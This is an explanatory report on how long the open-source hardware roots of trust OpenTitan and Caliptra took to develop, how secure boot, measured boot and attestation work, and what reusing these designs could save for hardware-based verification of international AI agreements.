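# How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took to develop, and what reusing them could save in AI chip governance

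## What a root of trust is and how a chip gets made

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust. A root of trust is the hardware and first code that the rest of a computer system relies on to check firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a device), hold secret keys and prove identity. Google and its partners began OpenTitan in 2018, and OpenTitan chips began shipping in Chromebooks in March 2026. In October 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a block for companies to build into their own data-center chips. Both projects did much of their work in public, so their records show roughly how long this kind of hardware takes to develop and can be used to estimate how much time a chipmaker could save by starting from the finished designs.

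The saving matters for AI governance because some proposals depend on governance features, which are functions that report or limit how people use an AI chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. Checking compliance through the chips would require security hardware that no operator can switch off undetected. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a plan for an open-source security processor that could be based on OpenTitan.

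Such hardware has to exist before an agreement can rely on it, and chips take a long time to make. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in chip design, puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months. AI tools are shortening it. OpenAI and Broadcom sent their Jalapeño chip to the factory after about nine months, and *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved typical development times. Both figures cover designing and building a company's own chip. Convincing a distrustful rival that the chip does what its maker promises is additional work, and the time it takes may not fall at the same rate.

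### From boot ROM to a signed report

When a chip powers on, the first code it runs is the boot ROM. Nobody can replace this code after manufacture, so OpenTitan's engineers keep theirs as simple as possible. It does minimal setup, checks the next piece of firmware and hands control to it.

Secure boot means running firmware only if it carries a valid signature. The signer puts the firmware through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that the factory can write only once. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes a procedure in which the boot ROM computes the hash of the next stage, checks the signature against it, and only then allows the processor to execute the region of memory holding that stage. That stage repeats the check on the code after it. The "Silicon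 Creator", which set up the device at manufacture, signs the stage directly after the boot ROM, and the "Silicon Owner", whoever currently owns the device, signs everything later.

Measured boot keeps a record of what ran. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it, as MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mjolnir*, and the root of trust folds that hash into a chain of secrets:

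new secret = F(old secret, hash of the next firmware)

Here F is a one-way function, and the chain starts from a secret unique to the chip. Each new secret yields a signing key, so changing the firmware changes the keys. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, also mixes in the chip's security state, so a chip has a different identity when its debugging access is unlocked than when it is locked.

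In the last step, attestation, the chip sends a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it is running. The certificate format in OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* has fields for a device identifier, the operating mode (normal, debug or not yet configured), and the hashes of the boot ROM and the next boot stage. A remote verifier follows the signatures back to a manufacturer it already trusts and compares the hashes with a list of approved firmware.

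Suppose the approved firmware for an AI chip counts hours of computing and reports the total, and an operator alters one instruction so that the count stays at zero. The old signature does not match the new hash, so secure boot will not run the altered image unless the operator can sign it again. The operator may well have a key to do so, as the owner of an OpenTitan device does for its own firmware. Secure boot will then accept the image, but measured boot still records the new hash, so the attestation report contains a value that is not on the verifier's list. The verifier can include a fresh random number in each request so that the operator cannot replay a report from before the change. The report shows the verifier that the firmware differs from the approved version, but not what the difference does.

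### Discrete and integrated designs

A root of trust can be a separate chip (discrete) or part of a larger one (integrated). OpenTitan's first chip, Earl Grey, is a small discrete microcontroller made by the chip company Nuvoton. It sits on the circuit board apart from the main processor. Caliptra is an integrated root of trust. It is an IP block (a reusable piece of chip design) that a company, called the integrator, builds into its own processor or AI accelerator.

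The root of trust's position affects security because a reasonably skilled physical attacker can bypass a discrete chip's checks by attaching a device to the wires between components. CHIPS Alliance considers a block inside the main chip much harder to defeat this way. The position also determines who does which work. Caliptra's specification covers logic and firmware, and leaves the integrator to adapt the block to a factory's process, add physical countermeasures, supply analog parts, test and initialize the finished chips, and obtain certification. In one of Caliptra's two operating modes, the integrator's own firmware must also measure each piece of code and pass the hash to Caliptra. The specification's threat table includes a chip that passes on false measurements, but the mitigation entry is blank.

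The two projects' milestones are therefore not equivalent. At an Earl Grey tapeout, the team sends the finished design of the complete product to the factory. A Caliptra release is source code, which an integrator must still build into a whole chip before there is a working part. A hardware fault in Earl Grey means remaking a small microcontroller, while one in Caliptra can mean remaking an AI chip, which costs more. This contrast applies to OpenTitan's first chip but not to all of the project's work. The roadmap in OpenTitan's *Since 2018* runs from discrete to integrated designs, and an integrated one, Darjeeling, has already gone to tapeout.

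### The stages of a chip project

Chip projects go through roughly the same stages whether the product is a microcontroller or an AI accelerator. Fixes get more expensive as a project advances, and their cost rises sharply at tapeout.

| Stage | What happens | What engineers can still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects write down what the chip must do | Anything, by rewriting text |
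| RTL | Designers write the logic as source code, at what engineers call register-transfer level | Anything, though large changes undo earlier testing |
| Design verification | Engineers simulate the logic and prove properties of it | Logic faults, by editing the RTL and testing again |
| RTL freeze | The team stops changing the logic | Critical faults only |
| Tapeout | The team sends the finished design to the factory | Nothing in the hardware of that batch |
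| Engineering samples | The factory returns a first batch of chips | Replaceable firmware, which can sometimes work around a hardware fault |
| Silicon validation | Engineers test the manufactured chips | The same; this is where they decide whether to make the chip again |
| Respin | The team does a further tapeout to fix faults found in those chips | Hardware and boot ROM, for new chips only |
| Production | The factory makes chips in volume | Replaceable firmware, and settings the factory writes into each chip |
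| Deployment | Customers run the chips in products | Replaceable firmware, by signed update |

In practice the stages overlap, and different parts of one chip can be at different stages. The OpenTitan project grades each block on two scales, D0 to D3 for design and V0 to V3 for verification. Once a block is feature-complete (D2), designers may only fix bugs and add security countermeasures, and after adding the countermeasures they may only fix bugs. A technical committee then signs off on the block and freezes it, but if a bug turns up later, the block goes back into development.

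OpenTitan's release notes give a real example of this. In the release candidate for its engineering samples, OpenTitan rated 14 of 35 blocks as design-complete and the other 21 slightly below that. Two blocks missed the team's target of 90% test coverage, but the team documented the risks and let both through. One was the USB block, which reached about 76% coverage and passed just under half of its tests. The team used a late engineering change order, a small correction to an almost finished design, to fix a block that violated the standard for a common two-wire connection. It left other known hardware faults for software to work around and dropped one requested feature because of the schedule.

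One of those leftover faults was in the controller for the analog-to-digital converter, which could get stuck in its normal-power mode while the rest of the chip slept, wasting power. Software on the engineering samples could make this less likely but not prevent it. The designers corrected the logic before the production tapeout. They also added longer hash functions and replaced the random-number generators that help protect two cryptographic blocks against attack. The second tapeout was therefore more than a respin in the strict sense, and the time between the two tapeouts was not all spent repairing faults.

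Respins are normal. Only 5% of respondents in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. A schedule that assumes one tapeout is optimistic for most chips, and probably more so for a chip whose security features must withstand attack.

The most important distinction after production is whether code can be replaced. In OpenTitan, signed updates can replace the code that runs after the boot ROM, but a flaw in the boot ROM or the RTL stays in every chip already made. As a partial remedy, OpenTitan chips have several slots for signing keys. If someone steals a key, the manufacturer can mark it invalid in chips it makes from then on, but this does not protect chips made earlier. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* also proposes patching a second boot ROM area through one-time fuses in integrated versions. If these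 measures can't fix a fault, the only full repair is to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion, assuming $30,000 each.

### Five meanings of "pre-validated"

Calling a design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra "pre-validated" can mean that engineers have verified it in simulation, that it has worked in manufactured silicon, that outsiders have reviewed it, that it holds a certificate, or that customers use it at scale. A design can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others, and each would save an integrator different work.

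Engineers verify a design in simulation before tapeout. For OpenTitan, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports coverage above 90% for the individual blocks and the whole Earl Grey design, with more than 40,000 tests running every night. Coverage is the share of the code, or of a list of planned situations, that the tests exercise. High coverage makes an unnoticed fault less likely but doesn't rule one out, and it counts only the situations somebody thought to list. Verification results also apply only to the version tested. In the status table in OpenTitan's *Hardware*, version 2.0.1 of the keyed-hashing block has the top grade for both design and verification, while version 2.1.0 is back at lower grades, D2 for design and V1 for verification. An integrator who uses the newer version, or edits the older one, has to redo some of the testing.

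A design is proven in silicon once it has worked as a manufactured chip. Testing a physical chip can catch problems that simulation handles poorly, such as those involving analog behavior and power. This evidence applies less well than simulation results to chips made with a different factory process, because the integrator has to redo the physical layout. OpenTitan has no formal grade for designs proven in silicon, but the project has said it may add a "Silicon Proven" stage once it decides what criteria a tapeout must meet.

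Outside review means that people other than the designers have looked for weaknesses. For example, *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes tests of OpenTitan engineering and production chips by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security laboratory. The laboratory worked with the design teams and assumed a strong attack model, and the results led to several hardening measures. A review's value depends on what the reviewers had access to and which attacks they tried.

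Certification means that an accredited body has confirmed that a particular product, in a particular configuration, meets a written standard. The certificate does not automatically extend to a new chip that contains the same block, which is presumably one reason Caliptra's specification leaves certification to the integrator. Certification also does not guarantee that a product will resist attack. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who, working on a laptop in 2020, broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

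Deployment at scale shows that a factory can make the part in volume and that it works in ordinary use. OpenTitan has been deployed at scale in Chromebooks. In March 2026, Google was still preparing its first data center deployment, which it expected later that year. Neither setting resembles the one that matters most for international agreements, where the chip's operator may be a state trying to defeat it.

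Being open source is separate from all five properties. Publishing the RTL lets anyone read, test and reuse a design, which is an advantage over closed parts. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the company had used off-the-shelf roots of trust since 2009 with little or no access to their source, so it could not fully assess their security. But a published design has not necessarily been tested. OpenTitan's public repository includes blocks at V0, the grade for a block whose test environment is still being built. Attackers can also read the code, and *SYNFI* (2022), a study of fault attacks on OpenTitan, gives this as a reason to verify the countermeasures rigorously.

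Published code also does not prove what is inside a given chip. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI chip could contain an open-source root of trust as a decoy, with no working connection to the rest of the chip. To rule this out, a verifier could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the design. The procedure is slow and expensive, though checking only the security block would be faster. An open design at least gives the verifier something to compare the chip with.

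## OpenTitan's dated record, from 2018 to shipping Chromebooks

Google and its partners announced OpenTitan in November 2019. In March 2026, 76 months later, Google reported that Chromebooks containing the first OpenTitan chip were on sale. The design took the first 43 of those months. Making the first chips, revising the design and getting the final chip into a product took the other 33. The partners had already worked on it for roughly one to two years before the announcement, so the whole project took more than seven years.

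### Google's earlier chips and the start of the project

In 2009, Google began shipping devices with roots of trust bought from other companies. By 2014, it had concluded that it could get more assurance only by investing in its own design. It was also finding it harder to buy parts with the right size, functions and cost. In 2017, it described its own chip, Titan, which it was using to secure servers and network cards in its data centers.

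Titan was proprietary, and Google was still buying equipment from other companies. In *Open-Source Silicon* (2026), Dominic Rizzo, who founded OpenTitan and led it at Google, traces the project to the question of how Google could keep buying off-the-shelf equipment and still hold it to a consistent security standard. Around 2014 he had pitched a wider program of verifiable open hardware to DARPA, the US military's research agency. He calls OpenTitan essentially the same program with a business reason behind it.

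The work began in 2018 with lowRISC, a non-profit company that grew out of the University of Cambridge in 2014 and hosts the project. lowRISC's *A Major Milestone for OpenTitan* gives 2019 as the starting year, but later announcements from both lowRISC and Google give 2018. They don't give a month, so the private phase before the launch lasted between 11 and 22 months.

OpenTitan launched publicly on 5 November 2019. Google's *OpenTitan* (2019) named lowRISC, ETH Zurich, Nuvoton, Western Digital and the security company G+D Mobile Security as partners, and listed data-center servers, storage and peripherals as the intended uses. The code already had 2,500 commits (recorded changes). At the launch briefing, covered in Computerworld's *OpenTitan* (2019), Rizzo said that half of the contributions now came from outside Google and that the partners were opening the project "mid development". Seagate,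 Winbond, Rivos and zeroRISC joined later. Rizzo now runs zeroRISC, a startup that sells security services built on OpenTitan, so he has a commercial interest in the project's reputation.

### Milestones and the months between them

The dates below come from announcements that Google and lowRISC made at the time. The intervals count calendar months.

| Milestone | Date | Months since previous milestone | Months since launch |
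|---|---|---|---|
| Public launch | 5 November 2019 | – | 0 |
| RTL freeze for engineering samples | 15 June 2023 | 43 | 43 |
| First Earl Grey tapeout | June 2023 | 0 | 43 |
| Validated chips | 13 February 2024 | 8 | 51 |
| Start of production | 6 February 2025 | 12 | 63 |
| Chromebooks on sale | 4 March 2026 | 13 | 76 |

The timeline on OpenTitan's website gives a different tapeout date, November 2023. That would be five months after the RTL freeze and only three months before the validated chips, and three months is very little time to manufacture and test a chip.

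The November date is almost certainly a mistake, because the text under that entry describes a different event, the early release of a "secure execution environment". lowRISC used the same words on 13 November 2023 to announce the first public version of Darjeeling, the integrated design. That announcement, lowRISC's *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* (2023), dates Earl Grey's tapeout to June. Two weeks earlier, lowRISC (2023) had already credited zeroRISC with a key role in the first tapeout and with leading the effort to validate the chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024), which announced the validated chips, also gives the June date.

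The meaning of "tapeout" in these announcements is less clear. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) states that the partners had released the design for "synthesis, layout and fabrication". Synthesis and layout turn the RTL into the physical drawing that a factory needs, and they usually take longer than two weeks. Nuvoton may have started on them with an earlier version of the code, or the partners may have used "tapeout" loosely for handing the RTL over. In the second case, the true tapeout came later in 2023, and layout took up some of the eight months before the partners had validated chips.

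### The 43 months before the RTL freeze

Earl Grey looked fairly complete by number of hardware blocks alone in December 2020, 13 months after the launch. Google's *OpenTitan at One Year* (2020) lists 29 blocks, 13 more than at launch, and announces that Google and Nuvoton were working together on the first chip. The design that the partners froze in June 2023 had 34 distinct blocks, according to lowRISC. These include accelerators for encryption, hashing and public-key cryptography, and a small processor core called Ibex. The chip runs two copies of Ibex in lockstep, so a disagreement between them can reveal a fault or an attack.

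Most of the remaining 30 months therefore seem to have gone into finishing and testing existing blocks. The number of blocks rose by less than a fifth, but the hardware code grew from about 141,000 lines to 500,000. The two line counts may not cover exactly the same files. The project also required every block to have standard software routines for operating it, which its engineers used to test the whole chip. In the first year they wrote these routines for 14 blocks, about half of the total.

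In the first year the partners also chartered a technical committee, which approved nine design proposals. They appointed 11 people with authority to merge code and published a security model covering boot, identity and changes of ownership. In June 2022 lowRISC bought NewAE Technology to add its security analysis tools to the project, according to lowRISC's *Featured News*.

Google has published figures for the project's size at several points:

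| Date | Commits | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 2,500 | 48 |
| December 2020 | over 6,100 | 100 |
| June 2023 | over 20,000 | 140 |
| February 2025 | over 24,200 | 176 |
| March 2026 | over 29,200 | over 275 |

These measures are rough, because a commit can correct a typo or add a whole block, and the December 2020 count includes Ibex, which has its own repository. lowRISC said the project had more than 165 contributors in June 2023. Still, about two-thirds of all commits up to March 2026 came before the RTL freeze, which is consistent with design taking most of the time.

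By the freeze, the team was running over 40,000 tests a night and Google was reporting coverage above 90%, the same figures it gave in March 2026. lowRISC was more careful in 2023, writing that coverage rates "typically exceed" 90%, which allows for the two blocks that missed the target. Google also claimed in 2026 that its figures met the highest industry standards. A pseudonymous commenter objected in a Hacker News discussion of the announcement, saying they had worked on projects that reached 100% for most of the design. They still called OpenTitan's level a decent commercial standard and far better than most open-source hardware. This is only one person's view, but "decent commercial standard" seems a fair description given the two exceptions.

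On 20 April 2023, about two months before the tapeout, lowRISC announced a feature freeze, after which the partners could fix and test the design but not add functions. OpenTitan then published release candidates on 13 May, 1 June and 29 June. In the first, 13 of 35 blocks had reached the verification grade that the team had set for the engineering samples, and by the last, 31 had.

The team did not finish one set of checks, which looks for errors in signals that pass between parts of a chip running on different clocks. These faults are hard to catch in ordinary simulation because they depend on small differences in timing. The design had passed an automated version of this check a few days before the May candidate, but late fixes to one block then produced 67 errors. The team expected most of them to need only paperwork and planned to clear them by the next milestone. The errors were still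 open at the end of June because of limits on staff and tools, according to the release notes. Meanwhile, the team had extended a second method, which tests for the same kind of fault in simulation, from 24 to 39 of its 43 test environments.

### From the first chips to Chromebooks

In the eight months after the tapeout, Nuvoton made a small batch of engineering samples and the partners tested them. In February 2024, lowRISC described the result as "commercial availability", which could be misleading because in May 2024 Nuvoton (2024) was still offering samples through an early-access program and promising volume production by 2025.

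During the next 12 months the partners reworked the chip. lowRISC's *Earlgrey-PROD.M2* lists the changes between the engineering samples and the planned production version. It is dated 8 April, and the year must be 2024 because it falls between the first tapeout and the start of production. Beyond the random-number, hashing and power fixes, there were changes of several kinds:

- **Faults.** A block that distributes random numbers had not been passing all of its warnings to the block that handles alerts. The engineers also fixed errors in how the chip communicates with memory and other devices.
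- **Resistance to attack.** The signal that turns on the lockstep check went from one bit to four, so that an attacker could not disable the check by flipping a single bit. The processor's register addresses also got an encoding that makes induced errors easier to detect.
- **Cost.** The engineers shrank several blocks, for example by replacing storage built from individual logic cells with denser memory.
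- **Keys.** The root keys for checking firmware moved from the boot ROM to memory that the factory writes once. A manufacturer can then choose its keys without changing the ROM.

These changes required repeating some of the verification. In April 2024, ten months after the first tapeout, lowRISC guaranteed only that every block had reached grade D2 for design and V1 for verification. Blocks without major changes kept higher grades. The remaining work was to finish the security hardening and verify the design again.

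OpenTitan's timeline has no entry for the second tapeout. It must have happened between April 2024 and 6 February 2025, when Google announced that fabrication had started and that production chips were available for lab testing. The second half of 2024 seems most likely, since the team had to finish verification first and Nuvoton then needed time to make the chips.

The final 13 months ran from that announcement to the one about Chromebooks. In February 2025 Google expected larger volumes from Nuvoton that spring. The application firmware was still to come, as was the reference code for provisioning, which means loading keys and identities into each chip. Work had begun on building the chip into Chromebooks due later that year, so its arrival also depended on the schedule for new laptops. Google has not broken the 13 months down any further, so it is hard to tell whether the chip, its firmware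 or the laptops delayed the release.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Google gave no date for the first chips when it launched the project. Rizzo told reporters only that the design was not ready for production. The partners made more specific forecasts later:

| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google: news of the first tapeout "in the coming months" | Tapeout in June 2023 |
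| June 2023 | Google: engineering samples by the end of 2023 | Validated samples announced in February 2024 |
| May 2024 | Nuvoton: volume production by 2025 | Start of production announced in February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Google: Chromebooks later in 2025 | On sale by March 2026 |
| February 2025 | Google: data centers shortly after Chromebooks | Still in preparation in March 2026 |
| March 2026 | Google: data centers later in 2026 | No apparent public confirmation by early December 2026 |

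The December 2020 forecast was by far the least accurate. Google promised only news about a tapeout, but that promise makes little sense unless the company expected one fairly soon, and the tapeout took another 30 months. In December 2020, the project had most of its blocks but not most of its code, so someone judging progress by the list of blocks would have been far too optimistic.

Forecasts made after the RTL freeze were more accurate. The partners roughly met the forecast for engineering samples, since they must have had the chips for some time before calling them validated. Chromebooks slipped past the end of 2025 by about two months at most. Google announced on 4 March 2026 that they were shipping but did not give the date of the first sale.

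Servers were the first use that Google named for OpenTitan, in 2019. In June 2023 Rizzo told Duo (*OpenTitan Chips Are on the Horizon*) that servers or industrial equipment might still come first, but the chip went into laptops instead. In March 2026 both Google and lowRISC expected a data-center deployment later that year. There appears to be no public confirmation that it has happened or that OpenTitan works at scale in data centers, where AI chips run. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* describes Earl Grey as already in mass production, but Chromebook sales would be enough to explain that. Google doesn't always announce what it installs in its own servers, so the chip could already be in use there.

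### How much of the time came from being first

Rizzo ends his 2026 slides by saying that open-source silicon "took longer". He compares an open-source project to a flywheel. Outsiders start to contribute only once there is enough code, testing, documentation and governance to build on, and the founders have to pay for all of that first. He thinks the threshold is higher for chips than for software. Chip designers have few free tools equivalent to software developers' free compilers, so it's hard for an outsider to try out a change and improve it.

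Electronic Design's *Open for Business*, based on an interview with Rizzo, reports that many engineers from open-source software were less familiar with the step-by-step way companies usually design hardware, while many hardware engineers knew less about how open-source projects work. According to lowRISC's *Silicon Commons*, this meant extra effort at the start on guidelines, training, documentation and automated testing. Most of this extra work came before the RTL freeze.

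It is hard to say how many months they added. The design took between 54 and 65 months from the start in 2018 to the RTL freeze. By one industry account, a chip's design cycle is usually 18 to 24 months, so OpenTitan's took 30 to 47 months longer. But it would be wrong to attribute all of the extra time to OpenTitan being the first open-source project of its kind, for two reasons.

One reason is that security chips are harder to build. Rizzo considers a secure microcontroller "significantly harder" than a general-purpose one, and a closed project would also have needed countermeasures against physical attack. The other reason is that OpenTitan's engineers wrote most of the digital blocks themselves, which Rizzo describes as years of work. Companies usually license many such blocks or reuse their own, so a normal design cycle leaves out much of the effort of creating them. Any company that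 started without existing blocks would have faced a similar delay, whether or not it published the results. Late in the project, OpenTitan's partners did work with chip companies to add proprietary parts that weren't worth the effort of building themselves.

Openness also saved some time. Earl Grey can check firmware with SPHINCS+, a signature scheme that should withstand attack by quantum computers. According to Rizzo's slides, a collaboration with academic cryptographers began in September 2022. The project merged the SPHINCS+ code in February 2023 and froze it into the boot ROM in June, nine months after the collaboration began. Rizzo estimates that doing the wider post-quantum work in-house would have taken five times the people and time. This estimate is best read as his opinion, because he gives no calculation for it and his company benefits from the claim.

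An engineer who spent about five years on OpenTitan at lowRISC wrote on Hacker News that outside researchers usually see a security chip only after its development is over, so their findings can improve only the second or third generation. With OpenTitan, their findings could improve the first. The engineer also said the project had ups and downs, but didn't describe the downs.

The 33 months after the RTL freeze look much more like what any new security chip would face. A factory must make samples, engineers must test them, and a product team must build the chip into a device. Rizzo contrasts the open-source project, which can change its code in hours, with the commercial product, which needs months of verification before manufacture and a tapeout costing tens of millions of dollars. None of this work or expense depends on whether the RTL is public. Inexperience may have added some time,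 because a team that had already built an earlier generation might have needed fewer changes between the engineering samples and production.

If most of the start-up work only had to be done once, later OpenTitan designs should go faster. The evidence so far is mixed. The partners worked on Earl Grey and Darjeeling in parallel, and released the early version of Darjeeling only five months after Earl Grey's first tapeout. But Google had begun work on a second-generation chip by March 2026, and lowRISC expects the design of Earl Grey 2 to continue through the first half of 2027. That is about 15 months of design for a team that already has the blocks, tests and contributors, although the new chip also adds features and moves to a different manufacturing process.

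## Caliptra's dated record, from 2022 specification to data-center chips

Caliptra's founders finished a first usable design much sooner than OpenTitan's partners did. The founders completed version 1.0 in February or March 2024, 16 or 17 months after announcing the project, while OpenTitan took 43 months from its public launch to an RTL freeze. But Caliptra 1.0 was only the source code for one block, and its progress into manufactured chips has been slower and harder to follow. By early December 2026, 50 months after the announcement, companies appear to have publicly named only a few chips that contain it. All of them help manage or secure servers, and none is an AI accelerator.

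### Why cloud companies wanted one root of trust

A cloud server combines chips from several companies. The main processor, AI accelerators, network card and storage drives all run their own firmware, and each vendor used to choose its own way to protect that firmware. Slides from the 2023 Hot Chips conference on chip design show a server with two different roots of trust and a component with none. The presenters called this variety a "massive drain" on the cloud company's operations and its customers' experience.

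The variety matters most to customers who use confidential computing, in which hardware protects their data even from the company running the server. These customers see the chips' measurements and must decide whether to trust them. When the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center designs, launched Caliptra, it said that confidential computing requires each chip to prove that it can be trusted. Customers can check this more easily if all the chips report the same way and anyone can read the design behind the reports.

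Cloud companies already had roots of trust for whole servers. SemiAnalysis (2022), a newsletter on the chip industry, noted that Microsoft, Google, HPE and Dell all used a separate chip for this, but that no standard equivalent existed inside individual processors. Google wanted one there because it does not trust anything outside the chip package. Its description of its server security lists connectors, circuit boards and cables among the parts it distrusts (Google, 2024).

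Money probably mattered too. Menting (2025) argues in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that chipmakers often charge a premium for their own security functions, while cloud companies want to offer such functions at cost. An open design gives cloud companies more control over the lowest layer of their servers without directly confronting their suppliers.

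Google and Microsoft buy enough chips to push other companies toward Caliptra. SemiAnalysis concluded from conversations with engineers that both would require it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy for their data centers. *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon* (Shah, 2024) reports that by April 2024 Google was working with suppliers to include it in CPUs, GPUs and other parts. Such purchasing rules could put a common root of trust into AI chips without government involvement, although neither company appears to have published a formal requirement.

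### Founders and votes

According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft and Google wanted different roots of trust in the chips they designed or bought. AMD received both requests and tried to get its customers to agree on one design. Nvidia joined later and had not started contributing as of late 2022.

Official accounts list four founders. Both versions can be true if Nvidia joined after the other three had begun but before the announcement on 18 October 2022, for which an Nvidia director supplied a statement. The companies do not appear to have published the month Nvidia joined or the date the private work began. The 16 months to version 1.0 are therefore a minimum, as are OpenTitan's 43 months, which also leave out a private phase.

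In December 2022 the founders moved Caliptra to CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open-source hardware. The group took responsibility for the RTL, tests and firmware, while the Open Compute Project kept the specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2022).

Anyone can attend Caliptra's weekly meetings, contribute code after signing a license agreement, or build the design into a chip. A technical committee of the four founding companies makes the main decisions and controls governance and the trademark. Major technical questions need a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's project slides. If each company has one vote, any three can overrule the fourth, and Google and Microsoft, the large buyers, would need the support of either AMD or Nvidia, the large sellers, to decide such a question.

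The same rule would apply to anyone adding a governance feature to the common design, and the founders have been wary of additions. AMD's Hemaprabhu Jayanna told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra was not "a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'". Microsoft's Bryan Kelly warned that security technologies get weaker as people put more functions inside the protected area.

The license permits a company to modify its own copy instead, but integrators should adopt the code unchanged, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2025) specification. The project also has an audit for companies that want to use the Caliptra name, and an integrator that changed the core might lose the right to use the name.

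### From reset to a signed measurement

Caliptra is a small computer inside the host chip. It has its own memory, encryption accelerators and a processor called VeeR, an open-source design that CHIPS Alliance already hosted. It runs the boot ROM, then the "first mutable code" (the earliest code that the manufacturer can still update), and then the runtime firmware.

The boot sequence works as follows:

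1. The host chip starts Caliptra, which begins running its boot ROM. Fuses hold a secret unique to the chip in encrypted form. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the secret with a key that is part of the RTL and puts the result in a key vault.
2. The boot ROM derives identity keys from the secret. One is the permanent identity that the manufacturer certifies. Another also depends on random values that can change after manufacture, so a new owner does not have to keep using the previous owner's identity.
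3. The boot ROM loads a firmware image containing the first mutable code and the runtime firmware. It checks signatures from the manufacturer and the owner, then measures and starts the first mutable code.
4. The first mutable code measures and starts the runtime firmware.
5. The runtime firmware waits for requests from the rest of the chip.

The sequence takes less than 200 milliseconds, according to CHIPS Alliance. In the basic arrangement, the host chip's own security engine boots at the same time and sends its measurements to Caliptra.

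It does so through a mailbox, a shared area of memory where the host writes a command and Caliptra writes its answer. To record a measurement, the host's firmware hashes the next piece of code and sends the hash with a command to store it. Caliptra then combines the hash with a register's current value. Software can only extend these registers in this way, not set them to a value of its choice, so later firmware cannot erase the record of what ran before it.

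Other mailbox commands request certificates or have Caliptra sign something for other software on the chip. Since version 1.2, the host can also submit a hash to check whether it is on a signed list of approved code, so Caliptra can help determine what the host runs as well as keep a record.

Even Caliptra's own firmware cannot read the keys in the vault. It refers to a key by a handle, and the hardware does the calculation. When the firmware requests a signed report of the measurement registers, it cannot choose the signing key or change the registers' contents. These limits are necessary because, for the most valuable secrets, the specification's threat model assumes that the attacker controls all the replaceable code on the chip, including Caliptra's.

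The presenters at Hot Chips compared Caliptra to a door that records who enters a room but not the decor. On an AI chip, Caliptra would not monitor the computations that run after startup, so a usage counter would need its own logic or firmware.

### What version 2.0 added and what integrators still supply

With version 1.x, the integrator needed a separate security engine for much of the work around Caliptra, such as controlling the fuses and recovering from damaged firmware. Version 2.0 includes an open design for this engine too, called the Caliptra Subsystem. Integrators can still use the core without it, which the project calls passive mode.

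The subsystem's main part is a second controller, the Manufacturer Control Unit. The Caliptra core checks, measures and loads this controller's firmware, which is specific to the host chip. The controller can start up other parts of the chip, control resets and enforce security policy. It has no encryption hardware, so it relies on the core for encryption. A company that wanted to add firmware for usage reporting or license checks would more naturally put it in this controller than in the core, whose code is supposed to be the same in every chip.

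Two further blocks control the fuses and the chip's lifecycle state (manufacturing, normal use or open for debugging). lowRISC has pointed out that some of Caliptra's blocks come from OpenTitan. The subsystem also supports streaming boot, in which another controller in the server sends the firmware when the chip starts.

The other large addition is a set of digital signatures that should withstand attack by quantum computers. Microsoft developed the accelerator for them, Adams Bridge, as open source. It is the largest single part of the design, with about 521,000 of 1.64 million logic gates in a 2025 count (Kelly, *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, 2025). Adams Bridge, the second controller and the main blocks around that controller make up almost half of the total, so version 2.0 was closer to a new design than to a revision of 1.0.

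Caliptra remains small, at about a quarter of a square millimeter in a modern manufacturing process, according to the 2.0 specification. That figure may cover only the core or even describe an earlier version, but a block several times that size would still take up little of a large data-center chip.

Integrators have to supply several parts that depend on the factory's process or on the host chip:

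- **Memories.** Caliptra needs a boot ROM and working memory. Kelly lists 521 KB for the firmware and another 64 KB for Adams Bridge.
- **Fuses.** Version 2.0 includes the logic that controls the fuses, but the physical fuses come from the integrator, who must also load each chip's secret safely at manufacture.
- **A noise source.** Caliptra needs physical randomness to generate keys. Its boot ROM sets the limits for the health checks on this source and, in production chips, locks them so that later code can't loosen them, according to CHIPS Alliance.
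- **Connections.** The integrator has to connect Caliptra to the host's clocks, power, resets and internal bus, and make sure that the host's firmware sends measurements at the right moments.
- **Firmware for the second controller.** CHIPS Alliance offers a reference boot ROM, an emulator and a small operating system, but the integrator writes the parts specific to its chip.

The specification strongly recommends that integrators add countermeasures against induced faults and attacks that measure power use, but it excludes attacks that involve opening the chip package. That exclusion may be reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but it is a serious omission if the operator is a hostile state.

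### Release dates

Published dates for Caliptra differ by up to three months because the project releases its parts separately. The RTL, boot ROM, first mutable code and runtime firmware each have their own version numbers, and the specification has its own revision history.

| Version | Date | What the date refers to | Months since announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 October 2022 | Specification and initial RTL | 0 |
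| 0.9 | August 2023 | Planned release of RTL and boot ROM | 10 |
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Release date on the project's roadmap | 16 |
| 1.0 | March 2024 | Specification | 17 |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Release date on the project's roadmap | 23 |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Release | 30 |
| 2.0 | July 2025 | Specification | 33 |
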